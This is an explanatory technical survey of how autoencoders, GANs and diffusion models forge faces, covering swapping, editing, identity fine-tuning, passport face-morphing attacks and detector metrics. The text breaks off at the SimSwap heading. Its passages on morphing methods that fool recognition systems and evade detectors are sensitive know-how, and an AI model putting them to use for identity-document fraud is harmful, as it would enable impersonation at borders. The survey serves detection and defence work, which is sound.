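# Diffusion models and face forgery: how the deepfake threat differs from that of GAN-based generators

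## How GANs and diffusion models produce a face

A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording of a person that a deep neural network has made or altered and that can pass for genuine. The term first referred to putting one person's face on another person's head, and now covers most kinds of synthetic portrait. Two families of neural network have driven much of the progress in making such faces. A generative adversarial network (GAN) turns a list of random numbers into an image in a single pass. A diffusion model starts from an image of pure noise and removes the noise over many steps. GANs date from 2014, and diffusion models reached comparable image quality around 2020 and 2021. The original face-swapping program instead used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it.

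The way a generator builds a face affects what a forger can do with it and which regularities remain in the pixels. A detector, a program that scores how likely an image is to be fake, can use those regularities.

### Four kinds of face forgery

*Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) sorts face forgeries into four types. A face swap puts the identity of a source face onto a target image or video and keeps the target's pose, expression, lighting and background. Attribute editing changes a feature such as hair colour or apparent age, but not identity or expression. Entire face synthesis makes a new face from noise, so the face need not belong to a real person. Reenactment animates a face with the pose and expression of a driving image or video. People usually call the result a talking head when it is a video of a person speaking, made from a still photograph and a driving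 video or audio track.

Swapping and reenactment are easy to confuse because both involve two people. Suppose a forger has a video of an actor and one photograph of a senator. A swap replaces the actor's face with the senator's but keeps the actor's performance, body and surroundings. Reenactment animates the senator's photograph to match the actor's movements.

### The autoencoder behind the first deepfakes

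An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder $f$ turns an image $x$ into a short code $z = f(x)$, and the decoder $g$ turns the code back into an image $\hat{x} = g(z)$. Training adjusts both networks to minimize the average squared difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ (Shirvani, 2026, *Image Generation Models*). The code has far fewer numbers than the image, so it can hold only what matters most for rebuilding the image.

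The original deepfake program had one encoder and two decoders. Call the person whose face the forger wants to insert A, and the person in the target video B. The encoder processes pictures of both people, while decoder A practises rebuilding only A and decoder B only B. Because one encoder serves both faces, its code comes to hold what they have in common, such as pose and expression, and each decoder supplies the features of its own person. To make the swap, the forger runs a frame of B through the shared encoder and then through decoder A:

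$$x_{\text{swap}} = D_A(E(x_B))$$

The output is A's face with B's expression. According to Li and colleagues, the main limitation is that the model works for only one pair of people, so a new pair needs new training.

Training with squared error can produce blurry images. If a strand of hair could lie in either of two places, the guess with the lowest expected error is a faint smear across both. Shirvani attributes the blurry output of variational autoencoders, a probabilistic version of the autoencoder, to this kind of averaging. FaceSwap-GAN, a successor to the original deepfake program, kept the autoencoder and added the central idea of a GAN, a loss from a second network that judges whether the output looks real.

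### GANs and StyleGAN

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained two networks against each other. The generator $G$ takes a random code $z$ and outputs an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and outputs its estimate of the probability that the image is real. Both networks work on the same quantity, which the discriminator's updates raise and the generator's updates lower:

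$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

For any fixed generator, the best discriminator outputs $p_{\text{data}}(x)/(p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x))$, where $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of real images and $p_g$ is the distribution of generated ones. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the game reaches its optimum when the two distributions are identical and the discriminator outputs one half everywhere. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every stage.

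In practice, training alternates between small updates to each network, and it can go wrong if either gets too far ahead of the other. Early on, the generated images are so poor that the discriminator rejects nearly all of them. If $D$ gives a fake a probability of 0.01, the slope of $\log(1-D)$ has a size of about 1, which gives the generator little to learn from. The slope of $\log D$ there is 100, so Goodfellow and colleagues suggested training the generator to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead. If the generator gets too far ahead, it may turn many different codes into the same image. Goodfellow and colleagues called this "the Helvetica scenario", but it is now usually called mode collapse.

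StyleGAN, a design from the chip company Nvidia, produced portraits of 1024 by 1024 pixels this way. In the generator that Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, describe, an eight-layer network first turns the random code $z$, a list of 512 numbers, into a second list of the same length, $w$. At each layer of the image-building network, a further learned transformation turns $w$ into a "style": one scale $y_s$ and one offset $y_b$ for every feature map, a feature map being a grid that records where some visual pattern occurs. The layer then resets each feature map $x$ to mean zero and unit variance and applies the style:

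$$\text{AdaIN}(x, y) = y_s\,\frac{x - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + y_b$$

The generator builds the picture from a 4 by 4 grid of points. The grid is the same for every face, so faces differ only because of the styles and the random noise added at each layer. The grid doubles in size eight times to reach its full size, with two layers at each of the nine resolutions. Each doubling fills in new points between the old ones, an operation called upsampling, which can leave regular patterns in the finished image.

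Because each style acts at one resolution, a user can change a face at one scale and mostly preserve the others. When Karras and colleagues copied the styles for the coarsest layers (4 to 8 points across) from one face to another, they transferred pose, face shape, general hair style and glasses. Copying the styles for the middle layers transferred smaller features and whether the eyes were open. The styles for the finest layers mainly affected the colour scheme and small-scale texture.

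### Diffusion: adding noise and learning to remove it

A diffusion model needs no discriminator. Its training data consist of real images to which a fixed procedure has added known amounts of noise, and its single network learns to estimate that noise. The standard formulation comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, who rescale pixel values from the usual range of 0 to 255 to a range of −1 to 1. Call the clean image $x_0$. Each of $T$ steps shrinks the image slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise, with a variance $\beta_t$ set in advance:

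$$q(x_t \mid x_{t-1}) = \mathcal{N}\!\left(\sqrt{1-\beta_t}\;x_{t-1},\; \beta_t I\right)$$

Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps and let $\beta_t$ rise from 0.0001 to 0.02. Nobody has to run the steps one by one, because a sum of Gaussian noises is itself Gaussian. Write $\bar\alpha_t$ for the product of all the factors $1-\beta_s$ up to step $t$. This cumulative signal factor falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, and it gives the noisy image at any step directly:

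$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

For example, suppose a bright pixel has the value $x_0 = 0.8$ (about 230 on the 0–255 scale), the noise draw is $\epsilon = -0.4$, and the signal factor is 0.25, which the schedule of Ho and colleagues reaches at around step 370. The clean pixel contributes $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$ and the noise contributes $0.866 \times (-0.4) = -0.346$. The noisy pixel is therefore about 0.054, close to mid-grey. By step 1,000 the weight on the clean pixel has fallen to about 0.006, so almost nothing of the picture remains.

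Training repeats a short loop. The program picks an image, a step number and a noise pattern at random, mixes them with the formula above, and shows the mixture and the step number to the network $\epsilon_\theta$. It then adjusts the network to reduce the squared error of its noise estimate:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_0,\,\epsilon}\left[\;\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2\;\right]$$

This simple loss gives nearly clean images less weight than the full probabilistic derivation would. Ho and colleagues found that it produced better-looking samples.

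A noise estimate is also an estimate of the clean image. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, obtain it by rearranging the mixing formula:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

If the network estimated the noise in the example as exactly −0.4, the recovered pixel would be 0.8, its original value. If it estimated −0.35 instead, the recovered pixel would be $(0.054 + 0.303)/0.5$, or about 0.71. An error of 0.05 in the noise therefore becomes an error of about 0.09 in the pixel. The same error would shrink to 0.005 at a signal factor of 0.99, and it would grow more than a hundredfold in the last steps of the noising process.

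This is why a diffusion model does not jump straight from noise to a finished face. Under heavy noise, many faces are consistent with what the network receives, and the estimate with the least squared error is an average of them, as blurry as the autoencoder's. The sampler takes only a small step towards that estimate and then computes a new one. In the procedure of Ho and colleagues, with $\alpha_t = 1-\beta_t$ and $z$ a fresh draw of noise, each step is:

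$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z$$

For the pixel in the example, the correction in one such step is about 0.003, while the fresh noise has a standard deviation of nearly 0.09. Broad structure forms first, and detail appears as the noise level falls.

Song and colleagues showed that the same trained network also works without the fresh noise and with most of the steps left out. Their sampler, DDIM, runs ten to fifty times faster than the original. It is also deterministic, so the same starting noise always yields the same image. When run backwards, DDIM can find starting noise that closely reproduces a given photograph, which is useful for editing real faces.

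### Latent diffusion and flow matching

Running a large network hundreds of times over every pixel takes a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, instead ran the diffusion process on an autoencoder's compressed representation of the image. An encoder shrinks the image by a factor $f$ in each direction; with $f = 8$, an image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 points. The diffusion model adds and removes noise only on that grid. When sampling ends, a decoder turns the grid into pixels in a single pass. Stable Diffusion, a widely used public image generator, uses this design.

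Latent diffusion models overlap with GANs in the decoder, the network that produces the final pixels. Rombach and colleagues trained their autoencoder, which includes the decoder, with a perceptual loss and a GAN-style adversarial loss. The perceptual loss compares images by the features a vision network extracts from them, and the adversarial loss comes from a discriminator that evaluates small patches. The decoder also upsamples as a GAN does.

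Some GANs also borrow from diffusion models. *Diffusion-StyleGAN2*, one of the generators examined in *Towards the Detection of Diffusion Model Deepfakes* (Ricker, Damm and colleagues, 2022), adds diffusion noise during training but keeps a GAN architecture. Autoregressive models, which some commercial image generators use, belong to neither family. They produce an image piece by piece, with each piece conditional on those before it. Other companies do not disclose how their generators are designed, so a picture's appearance does not prove which family of model made it.

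Flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, replaces the noise estimate with a velocity. Lipman, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling*, train a network to predict the direction and speed in which a noisy sample should move to become data, and they show that the usual diffusion paths are special cases of their scheme. The most popular choice is a straight line. In the notation above, and in the simplified form that Luo, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams*, use for face swapping in video, the sample at noise level $\sigma$ and its target velocity are:

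$$x_\sigma = (1-\sigma)\,x_0 + \sigma\,\epsilon, \qquad v = x_0 - \epsilon$$

For the same pixel and noise, the velocity is constant at $0.8 - (-0.4) = 1.2$. The sample is at 0.2 halfway along the path, and a single full step at that velocity would take the noise exactly to the pixel. During sampling, however, the network receives only the noisy sample, which could have come from many images, and the velocity it has learned is an average over them. The combined paths therefore bend somewhat, and Lipman and colleagues note that straight lines for single examples do not make the whole flow optimal. The paths are still straighter than those of ordinary diffusion, so sampling needs fewer steps.

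### Conditioning and guidance

So far the network has produced some face or other. To get a particular one, a developer gives it a condition $c$ along with the noisy image, and the noise estimate becomes $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)$. In the system of Rombach and colleagues, a text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, and layers of cross-attention link those vectors to the image. Each position in the noisy grid supplies a query $Q$, each text vector supplies a key $K$ and a value $V$, and the layer computes

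$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of a key. Positions whose queries match the key for "glasses", say, receive more of the content belonging to that word. An image can serve as a condition too. The simplest method stacks it with the noisy grid as extra input channels, as in inpainting, where the model fills a masked region to fit its surroundings. A vector that describes a person's face can also take the place of the text.

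Conditioning alone often follows a prompt only loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced the usual remedy. During training, the program sometimes replaces the condition with an empty one, $\varnothing$, so that a single network learns to work both with and without it. During sampling, the network makes both estimates at every step, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them:

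$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing)$$

Suppose that for the pixel above the estimate is −0.35 with the prompt and −0.30 without it. With $w = 2$, the guided estimate is −0.45. The recovered pixel is 0.63 without the prompt, 0.71 with it and 0.89 with guidance, so guidance pushes the pixel past the conditional model's own value. Many descriptions, including *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022), write the rule with a "guidance scale" $s = 1+w$. Stronger guidance makes images fit the prompt better and look more alike.

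### Stability, variety, speed and control

Diffusion models train more stably than GANs mostly because of their training targets. A GAN's generator learns from a discriminator that changes throughout training, whereas a diffusion model learns to estimate noise that the program added, so the right answer never changes. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, note that GANs often collapse without carefully chosen settings, and Rombach and colleagues likewise report that diffusion models avoid mode collapse.

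Dhariwal and Nichol compared their diffusion model, ADM, with leading GANs on precision and recall. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the range of the real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the range of the generated ones. A generator with higher recall covers more of the variety in its training data. Some of their runs used classifier guidance, an older method that steers the sampler with a separate image classifier and has a similar effect to the method above.

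| Training images | Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds of object) | BigGAN-deep, a GAN | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| ImageNet | ADM, no guidance | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| ImageNet | ADM, guidance scale 1 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| ImageNet | ADM, guidance scale 10 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| Bedrooms | StyleGAN, a GAN | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Bedrooms | ADM, no guidance | 0.66 | 0.51 |

Without guidance, ADM covers more than twice as much of ImageNet as the GAN does. Strong guidance removes most of that lead, and on bedrooms ADM hardly leads even without it. None of these images are portraits, but aligned faces are a narrow subject, closer to bedrooms than to ImageNet, so the advantage in variety is probably smaller for plain headshots than for ImageNet. This advantage should matter more when a forger wants a particular person in an arbitrary scene.

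GANs were much faster than diffusion models. A GAN makes an image in one pass through its network, whereas Dhariwal and Nichol used 25 to 1,000 passes with their diffusion models. Song and colleagues estimated that the original diffusion sampler would take nearly 1,000 hours to make 50,000 images of 256 by 256 pixels on one graphics card, or about 72 seconds each. Speed also depends on the size of the network, and in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Image Synthesis with GANs* (2023), the diffusion model DiT matched StyleGAN-XL in quality but had four times as many parameters. The gap in speed has since narrowed. Luo and colleagues report a flow-matching face swapper that processes 20 video frames per second on a single consumer card, though only after they restricted the computation to the region around the face.

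Whether a GAN or a diffusion model is easier to control depends on the task. StyleGAN lets the user smoothly adjust pose, features or colouring within the kind of portrait it was built for, but to edit a real photograph the user must first find a latent code that reproduces it. A diffusion model accepts a sentence, a mask or a reference picture, and one trained network can do many tasks. For a forger with little technical skill, this flexibility is the greater practical change.

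### How researchers score a detector

A detector gives each image a score, and an operator picks a threshold above which images count as fake. Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but also flags more real images. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random fake scores higher than a random real image, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. The equal error rate is the share of fakes missed at the threshold where the same share of real images is wrongly flagged, and lower is better. The detection rate at 1% false alarms is the share of fakes caught at the threshold where the detector flags one real image in a hundred.

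These measures can give very different impressions of the same detector. Suppose a detector scores 5% of real photographs, perhaps heavily compressed ones, above every fake and the other 95% below every fake. Its AUROC is 95% and its equal error rate is 5%, which both look good. But any threshold strict enough to flag only 1% of real photographs is above every fake's score, so the detector catches no fakes.

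Ricker and colleagues call the AUROC overly optimistic because it measures a detector's potential performance, while the best threshold is usually unknown in practice. They also report the detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate, with social media filtering in mind. Even 1% is high at that scale, since a detector would wrongly flag 10,000 of every million genuine photographs.

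## Editing photographs of real people

A generator that starts from random numbers usually produces a stranger's face. To alter a photograph of a real person with a GAN, a forger has to find an input code that makes the GAN reproduce the photograph, whereas a diffusion model can start from the photograph itself.

### Finding a real face in StyleGAN

The search for a code is called GAN inversion. Given a photograph $x$, a program looks for the style code $w$ whose generated image $G(w)$ differs least from it:

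$$w^* = \arg\min_w \Delta(x, G(w))$$

Here $\Delta$ measures the difference between two images. The program can run this search afresh for each photograph, which is slow, or use an encoder that outputs a suitable code in one pass. The edit itself is simple. Researchers compare the codes of, say, smiling and unsmiling faces and find a direction $n$ in the code space that separates the two groups. Moving a distance $\alpha$ along that direction and regenerating the image makes the person smile:

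$$x_{\text{edit}} = G(w^* + \alpha n)$$

Many real faces have no exact code. StyleGAN normally feeds the same 512 numbers to every layer, and those numbers come from a mapping network that produces only a limited range of codes. Researchers found they could reproduce photographs much better by giving each of the 18 layers its own code, or 9,216 numbers in all, and by allowing codes that the mapping network would never produce. But Tov, Alaluf and colleagues showed in *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation* (2021) that this extra freedom makes editing worse. They took an image generated from an ordinary code, inverted it into the larger space to get a nearly identical copy, and applied the same edits to both. The edits worked cleanly on the original but warped shapes in the copy. Two codes can therefore produce the same picture but give different results after the same edit,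 probably because the generator was never trained on codes far from its usual range.

With their own encoder, Tov and colleagues accept a slightly less faithful copy in return for better edits. The encoder outputs one code plus a small offset for each further layer, $(w, w+\Delta_1, \dots, w+\Delta_{17})$, and its training keeps the results close to ordinary codes. For a forger, this means the copy looks slightly less like the person, which matters most when the audience knows the face well.

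Pivotal tuning, a later method, is meant to avoid the compromise by adjusting the generator too. It first finds a code that roughly reproduces the photograph, then retrains the generator slightly until that code yields the photograph itself. The first step still involves the trade-off. According to *Cycle Encoding of a StyleGAN Encoder for Improved Reconstruction and Editability* (2022), a longer search for the initial code brings the final image closer to the photograph but makes it harder to edit, perhaps because the code overfits to a single picture.

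StyleGAN also needs aligned faces. The usual face model was trained on 70,000 portraits in which the eyes, nose and mouth sit in standard positions, so an editor has to rotate and crop each photograph to match, then paste the result back. The model tends to badly reconstruct anything rare in those portraits, such as a hand across the mouth. Blasingame and Liu (2023) found in *Leveraging Diffusion For Strong and High Quality Face Morphing Attacks* that a StyleGAN2 pipeline consistently darkened even plain studio portraits if they were taken against a light background.

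### Starting from the photograph itself

The simplest diffusion edit, SDEdit, partly noises a photograph and then denoises it under a new text prompt. The user's main control is how much noise to add. *DiffusionFace* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024), which presents a dataset of 600,000 real and generated faces, edited portraits with Stable Diffusion at strengths of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, where 1 would mean pure noise. On the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, the photograph would keep a weight of about 0.63, 0.28 and 0.08 respectively. Stable Diffusion's own schedule adds noise more gradually, but the photograph's weight still falls as the strength rises.

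The noise that SDEdit adds to a photograph averages out over large patches of colour but swamps details a few pixels wide. SDEdit therefore preserves composition, lighting and colour better than the fine details that a person's identity depends heavily on, such as the shape of an eyelid. At low strength the person remains recognisable but the edit can change little, while at high strength the model may produce a different person in the same pose.

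Deterministic inversion keeps more of the photograph. Instead of adding random noise, it runs the DDIM sampler backwards, recombining the estimates of the clean image and the noise at the next higher noise level:

$$x_{t+1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t+1}}\;\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t+1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$$

Running the sampler forwards from the resulting noise with a different prompt produces the edit. The method is only approximate because the step from noise level $t$ up to $t+1$ uses the network's noise estimate at level $t$, while the step back down uses its estimate at level $t+1$. The small differences add up over many steps, and strong guidance enlarges them, so the face and background can drift from the original photograph.

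Inpainting confines the change to a region. The user supplies a mask $m$ that equals 1 where the picture should change and 0 elsewhere. One version of the method overwrites the unmasked part at every step with a suitably noised copy of the photograph:

$$x_{t-1} = m \odot x_{t-1}^{\text{gen}} + (1-m) \odot x_{t-1}^{\text{photo}}$$

For this kind of edit, Chen and colleagues masked noses, eyes, mouths, eyebrows, hair or whole faces and prompted the model with phrases such as "Narrow Eyes". The area outside the mask stays almost unchanged. A latent diffusion model's decoder redraws every pixel, which alters this area slightly, but an editor can paste the original pixels back. Inside the mask, the model generates a plausible feature rather than the person's own. Masking the whole face therefore produces a stranger with the original hair and background, unless the model also receives an identity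 to reproduce, as in some face-swapping methods.

Such edits can be hard to spot because much of the picture is real. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Facial Forgery Detection*, asked 70 people to judge 200 images each, half of them genuine. Participants' accuracy was 28%, 41% and 68% on the three face-editing methods, against 65% and 72% on the output of the text-to-image systems Midjourney and Stable Diffusion XL. The researchers suggest that an edited photograph keeps the lighting and texture of the original. Accuracy varied widely among the editing methods, which shows that how well the edit is done also matters.

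Most editing models of 2025 and 2026 need only a photograph and a typed instruction, such as "take off the glasses", with no mask or noise setting. InstructPix2Pix, a modified version of Stable Diffusion from 2022, was trained to do this on hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples, each with a picture, an instruction and an edited picture. It receives the encoded photograph as extra channels beside the noisy grid. FLUX.1 Kontext, which Black Forest Labs released in 2025 and describes as a flow-matching model, instead puts the photograph and the noisy image into one sequence, so that its attention layers can carry features from the photograph to the new image. Some editors don't use diffusion. OpenAI describes the image generator it added to ChatGPT in March 2025 as autoregressive.

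Instruction-based editors usually preserve the person, clothing and setting well enough for casual viewers, and they can make changes that no mask could define in advance, such as turning a head. But they generally redraw the whole picture and rely only on their training to keep the unedited parts the same. An unrelated edit can subtly change a face, and these changes can build up over several edits.

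### Making a model draw one particular person

An edit is limited by the photograph it starts from. To put someone in an entirely new scene, a forger needs a model that can generate images of that person on request. The forger can either retrain a general model on photographs of the person or attach a module that gives the model a description of the face.

DreamBooth, a method from Google researchers, takes the first route. It fine-tunes the model on a few photographs of a person, typically three to five, paired with a rare word that stands for that person. With so few examples, the model can overfit and keep repeating the same pose or background. If the person is a man, it can also start giving every man his face, so the training mixes in ordinary pictures of other people.

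Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes fine-tuning cheaper. It freezes each weight matrix $W$ and learns only a correction to it, as the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 1,280 rows and 1,280 columns, it holds about 1.6 million numbers. With a rank of 8, $B$ and $A$ together hold 20,480, or about 1.3% as many. The correction for a person therefore fits in a small file that is easy to share. In *StableMorph*, Kabbani, Raja and colleagues (2025) trained such corrections for Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose denoising network has roughly 860 million weights. They used one photograph per person, and the fine-tuning took about 33 minutes.

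An identity adapter avoids this step. Its developers train it once, on many people, and afterwards it works for a new face without further training. IP-Adapter, a widely used design, adds a second cross-attention layer beside the one that handles the text:

$$\text{Attn}(Q, K_{\text{text}}, V_{\text{text}}) + \lambda\,\text{Attn}(Q, K_{\text{id}}, V_{\text{id}})$$

The original version takes its keys and values from a general image encoder. Versions for faces use an identity embedding, the vector that a face-recognition network computes for a face. The queries still come from the noisy picture, so they determine layout and pose. The embedding supplies the facial features, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly it influences the result. InstantID also uses the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth corners to guide generation. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding Facial Identity against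 Diffusion-based Face Swapping via Cascading Pathway Disruption*, group InstantID with the later Face-Adapter as lightweight modules that transfer an identity without extensive retraining. They also note that the process is vulnerable because it depends on a chain of face detection, embedding and attention. Their defence adds faint changes to a photograph that disturb each link, so that errors accumulate.

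| | Fine-tuning (DreamBooth, LoRA) | Identity adapter (IP-Adapter, InstantID) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs needed | Usually a few; one in StableMorph | One is enough; StableMorph used ten |
| Preparation per person | About 33 minutes in StableMorph | One pass through a recognition network per photograph |
| What carries over | General appearance, including hair and skin | Mainly what the embedding records |
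| Typical failure | Copies the pose or setting of the training photographs | Loses details that the embedding leaves out |

Likeness is harder to compare. Researchers usually measure it as the cosine similarity between a face recognition network's embeddings of the generated face and of a real photograph. This measure favours adapters, which take a similar embedding as input. The network also learns to ignore hairstyle and lighting, so a picture can score well and still look wrong to someone who knows the person. Fine-tuning learns from the pixels and can capture such details, but its success depends on the photographs and on when training stops. Kabbani and colleagues used both methods, fine-tuning with LoRA for appearance and adding an adapter for identity.

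Methods of the same type can differ in how realistic their pictures look. LoRA and DreamBooth both fine-tune the model, but in the test by Cheng and colleagues, people judged LoRA images with 33% accuracy and DreamBooth images with 77%.

### One passport photograph that matches two people

Face morphing uses these techniques to create an image of a fictional person who resembles two real people. If one of them obtains a genuine passport with the morphed photograph, the other may be able to travel on it. The risk is greatest where applicants supply their own pictures. Blasingame and Liu cite a 2018 report that a German activist had received a passport with a photograph blending his face with an Italian politician's.

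The oldest morphing programs mark corresponding points on two faces, warp both to an average shape and blend the pixels. This preserves both identities well but often leaves ghostly edges around the hair, nostrils and pupils. GAN methods blend latent codes instead of pixels. MIPGAN-II inverts both photographs into StyleGAN2, averages the two codes and then adjusts the result so that a face-recognition network scores it as similar to both people. Because the method relies on inversion, the morph lacks any details of either face that StyleGAN2 cannot reproduce.

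*MorDIFF* (Damer, Fang and colleagues, 2023) replaced StyleGAN with a diffusion autoencoder, which represents a photograph with two codes. A short semantic code captures features such as face shape and hair colour. The second code, a noise pattern found by deterministic inversion, holds the remaining detail, such as the direction of individual hairs. Because the two codes together reproduce a photograph closely, less of each identity is lost before blending.

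The semantic codes can simply be averaged, but the noise patterns need more care. Two unrelated noise patterns $u$ and $v$ are nearly at right angles. Their plain average has only about 71% of the usual strength, and the diffusion model never saw such weak noise at that step in training. MorDIFF uses spherical interpolation, which at the halfway point is

$$\frac{\sin(\theta/2)}{\sin\theta}\,(u + v)$$

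where $\theta$ is the angle between them. At 90 degrees each pattern gets a weight of 0.71 instead of 0.5, and the blend has full strength. The difference shows in the results. When Blasingame and Liu tried plain averaging in a similar system, the faces came out darker and too smooth, and the share that fooled the recognition system ArcFace fell from 88% to 69%.

This match rate counts a morph as successful only if the system matches it to both people. Damer and colleagues tested four recognition systems, each set to accept one impostor in a thousand. They made 1,000 MorDIFF morphs from studio portraits of 102 people, pairing the faces that looked most alike, as a competent forger would.

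| Morphing method | ElasticFace | CurricularFace | MixFaceNet | PocketNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCV (pixel blending) | 98.0% | 98.6% | 96.3% | 97.0% |
| WebMorph (pixel blending) | 98.6% | 98.8% | 98.4% | 98.8% |
| MIPGAN-I (GAN) | 84.5% | 89.0% | 88.7% | 90.0% |
| MIPGAN-II (GAN) | 77.8% | 83.2% | 83.6% | 85.7% |
| MorDIFF (diffusion) | 94.8% | 96.8% | 95.8% | 94.9% |

Diffusion morphs usually beat GAN morphs, but their match rates only approach those of the old pixel-blending programs. Their advantage over those programs is a cleaner image. The margin over GANs varies with the recognition system and the photographs. On studio portraits, Blasingame and Liu measured match rates of 88% for their diffusion morphs and 57% for MIPGAN-II against ArcFace, but 28% and 31% against the older FaceNet.

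Later methods made the match rates higher still. Blasingame and Liu (2024), in *Greedy-DiM*, steer the sampler while it runs. At each step their program takes the current estimate of the finished face, compares it with both people using a recognition network, and adjusts the noise estimate to reduce this loss:

$$d_a + d_b + |d_a - d_b|$$

Here $d_a$ and $d_b$ are the distances from the morph to each person. The sum always equals twice the larger distance, so the program keeps improving the weaker likeness, which determines whether a morph succeeds. On 500 pairs of faces, the strongest version fooled all three recognition systems every time. Basic diffusion morphs succeeded 83% to 93% of the time, and MIPGAN-II morphs 65% to 72%. The steering network and one of the tested systems were different ArcFace models, so the perfect score may partly reflect similarities between recognition networks.

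Most earlier methods produce a tight crop of the face, whereas a passport photograph shows the whole head. In *StableMorph*, Kabbani and colleagues averaged the LoRA corrections of two people, blended their identity embeddings and used Stable Diffusion to generate a complete portrait. The resulting morphs fooled recognition systems about as well as those from earlier methods, though slightly less well on one of the two datasets. On studio portraits, they scored 96.5 for sharpness, compared with 95.7 for the genuine photographs, 75.3 for MorDIFF and 30.1 for MIPGAN-II. They therefore lack the poor image quality that many morph detectors treat as a warning sign.

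Whether diffusion morphs are harder to detect than GAN morphs depends mostly on the detector's training data. The table gives equal error rates, where a lower rate means the morphs were easier to detect. A rate above 50% means the detector tended to rank the morphs as more genuine than the real photographs.

| Study and detector | Morphs in training | MIPGAN-II | Diffusion morphs |
|---|---|---|---|
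| Damer and colleagues, Inception | Pixel blends of synthetic faces | 16.2% | 5.3% (MorDIFF) |
| Damer and colleagues, Inception | Printed and scanned pixel blends | 39.7% | 95.4% (MorDIFF) |
| Blasingame and Liu | Pixel blends (OpenCV) | 26.5% | 82.8% (DiM-A) |
| Blasingame and Liu | MIPGAN-II | 3.9% | 54.9% (DiM-A) |
| Blasingame and Liu | DiM-A | 52.9% | 1.0% (DiM-A) |

A detector trained on GAN morphs fails on diffusion morphs, and vice versa. Damer and colleagues tried six detectors trained only on pixel blends, and found MorDIFF easier to detect than either MIPGAN version for four of them and harder for the other two. Training on one diffusion method does not fully prepare a detector for another. The detector trained on DiM-A had an error rate of 17.2% on the strongest Greedy-DiM morphs.

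An earlier experiment by Blasingame and Liu shows how badly a detector can fail on an unfamiliar family of morphs. They trained a detector on four kinds of morph and tested it on a fifth. When the fifth kind was diffusion, accuracy on it fell to 14% on studio portraits, while it stayed above 95% for GAN morphs. The five kinds included two StyleGAN-based methods and two pixel-blending ones, so only diffusion had no similar method in the training data. The gap would probably have been smaller with a second diffusion method, so the experiment doesn't establish that diffusion morphs are especially hard to detect.

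Some recent detectors catch diffusion morphs more easily than other morphs. In *FD-MAD*, Paulo, Proença and Neves (2026) measure how far a picture's spectrum departs from the smooth decline typical of natural photographs, both over the whole face and around the eyes, nose and mouth. They trained their detector only on pixel blends of synthetic faces, and its equal error rate was 0% on MorDIFF, 7.2% on MIPGAN-II and 18.4% on WebMorph. MorDIFF relies on one publicly available autoencoder, so the perfect score may not extend to images from Stable Diffusion. The MIPGAN-II result is also weaker than its error rate suggests, because the detector would have to reject every genuine photograph to miss only 1% of those morphs.

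In *R-FLoRA*, Ramachandra (2026) tested a detector on seven morphing methods, three of them based on diffusion. The detector had been trained on all seven, so only the people and cameras were new. Its equal error rate, averaged over the methods, was 7.1% on one unfamiliar set of photographs and 15.3% on another, lower than the rates of the nine competing detectors. At the second rate, a passport office would reject about 15 of every 100 honest applicants and accept about 15 of every 100 morphs.

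## Swapping one person's face for another's

A face swapper combines one person's identity with another person's pose, expression, lighting and surroundings. The original deepfake program stored the identity in a decoder trained on pictures of one person. Most later swappers, whether GANs or diffusion models, take the identity from an embedding, so a single photograph of a new person is enough. They differ mainly in how they preserve the rest of the target frame and how long they take.

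### SimSwap: one pass per frame

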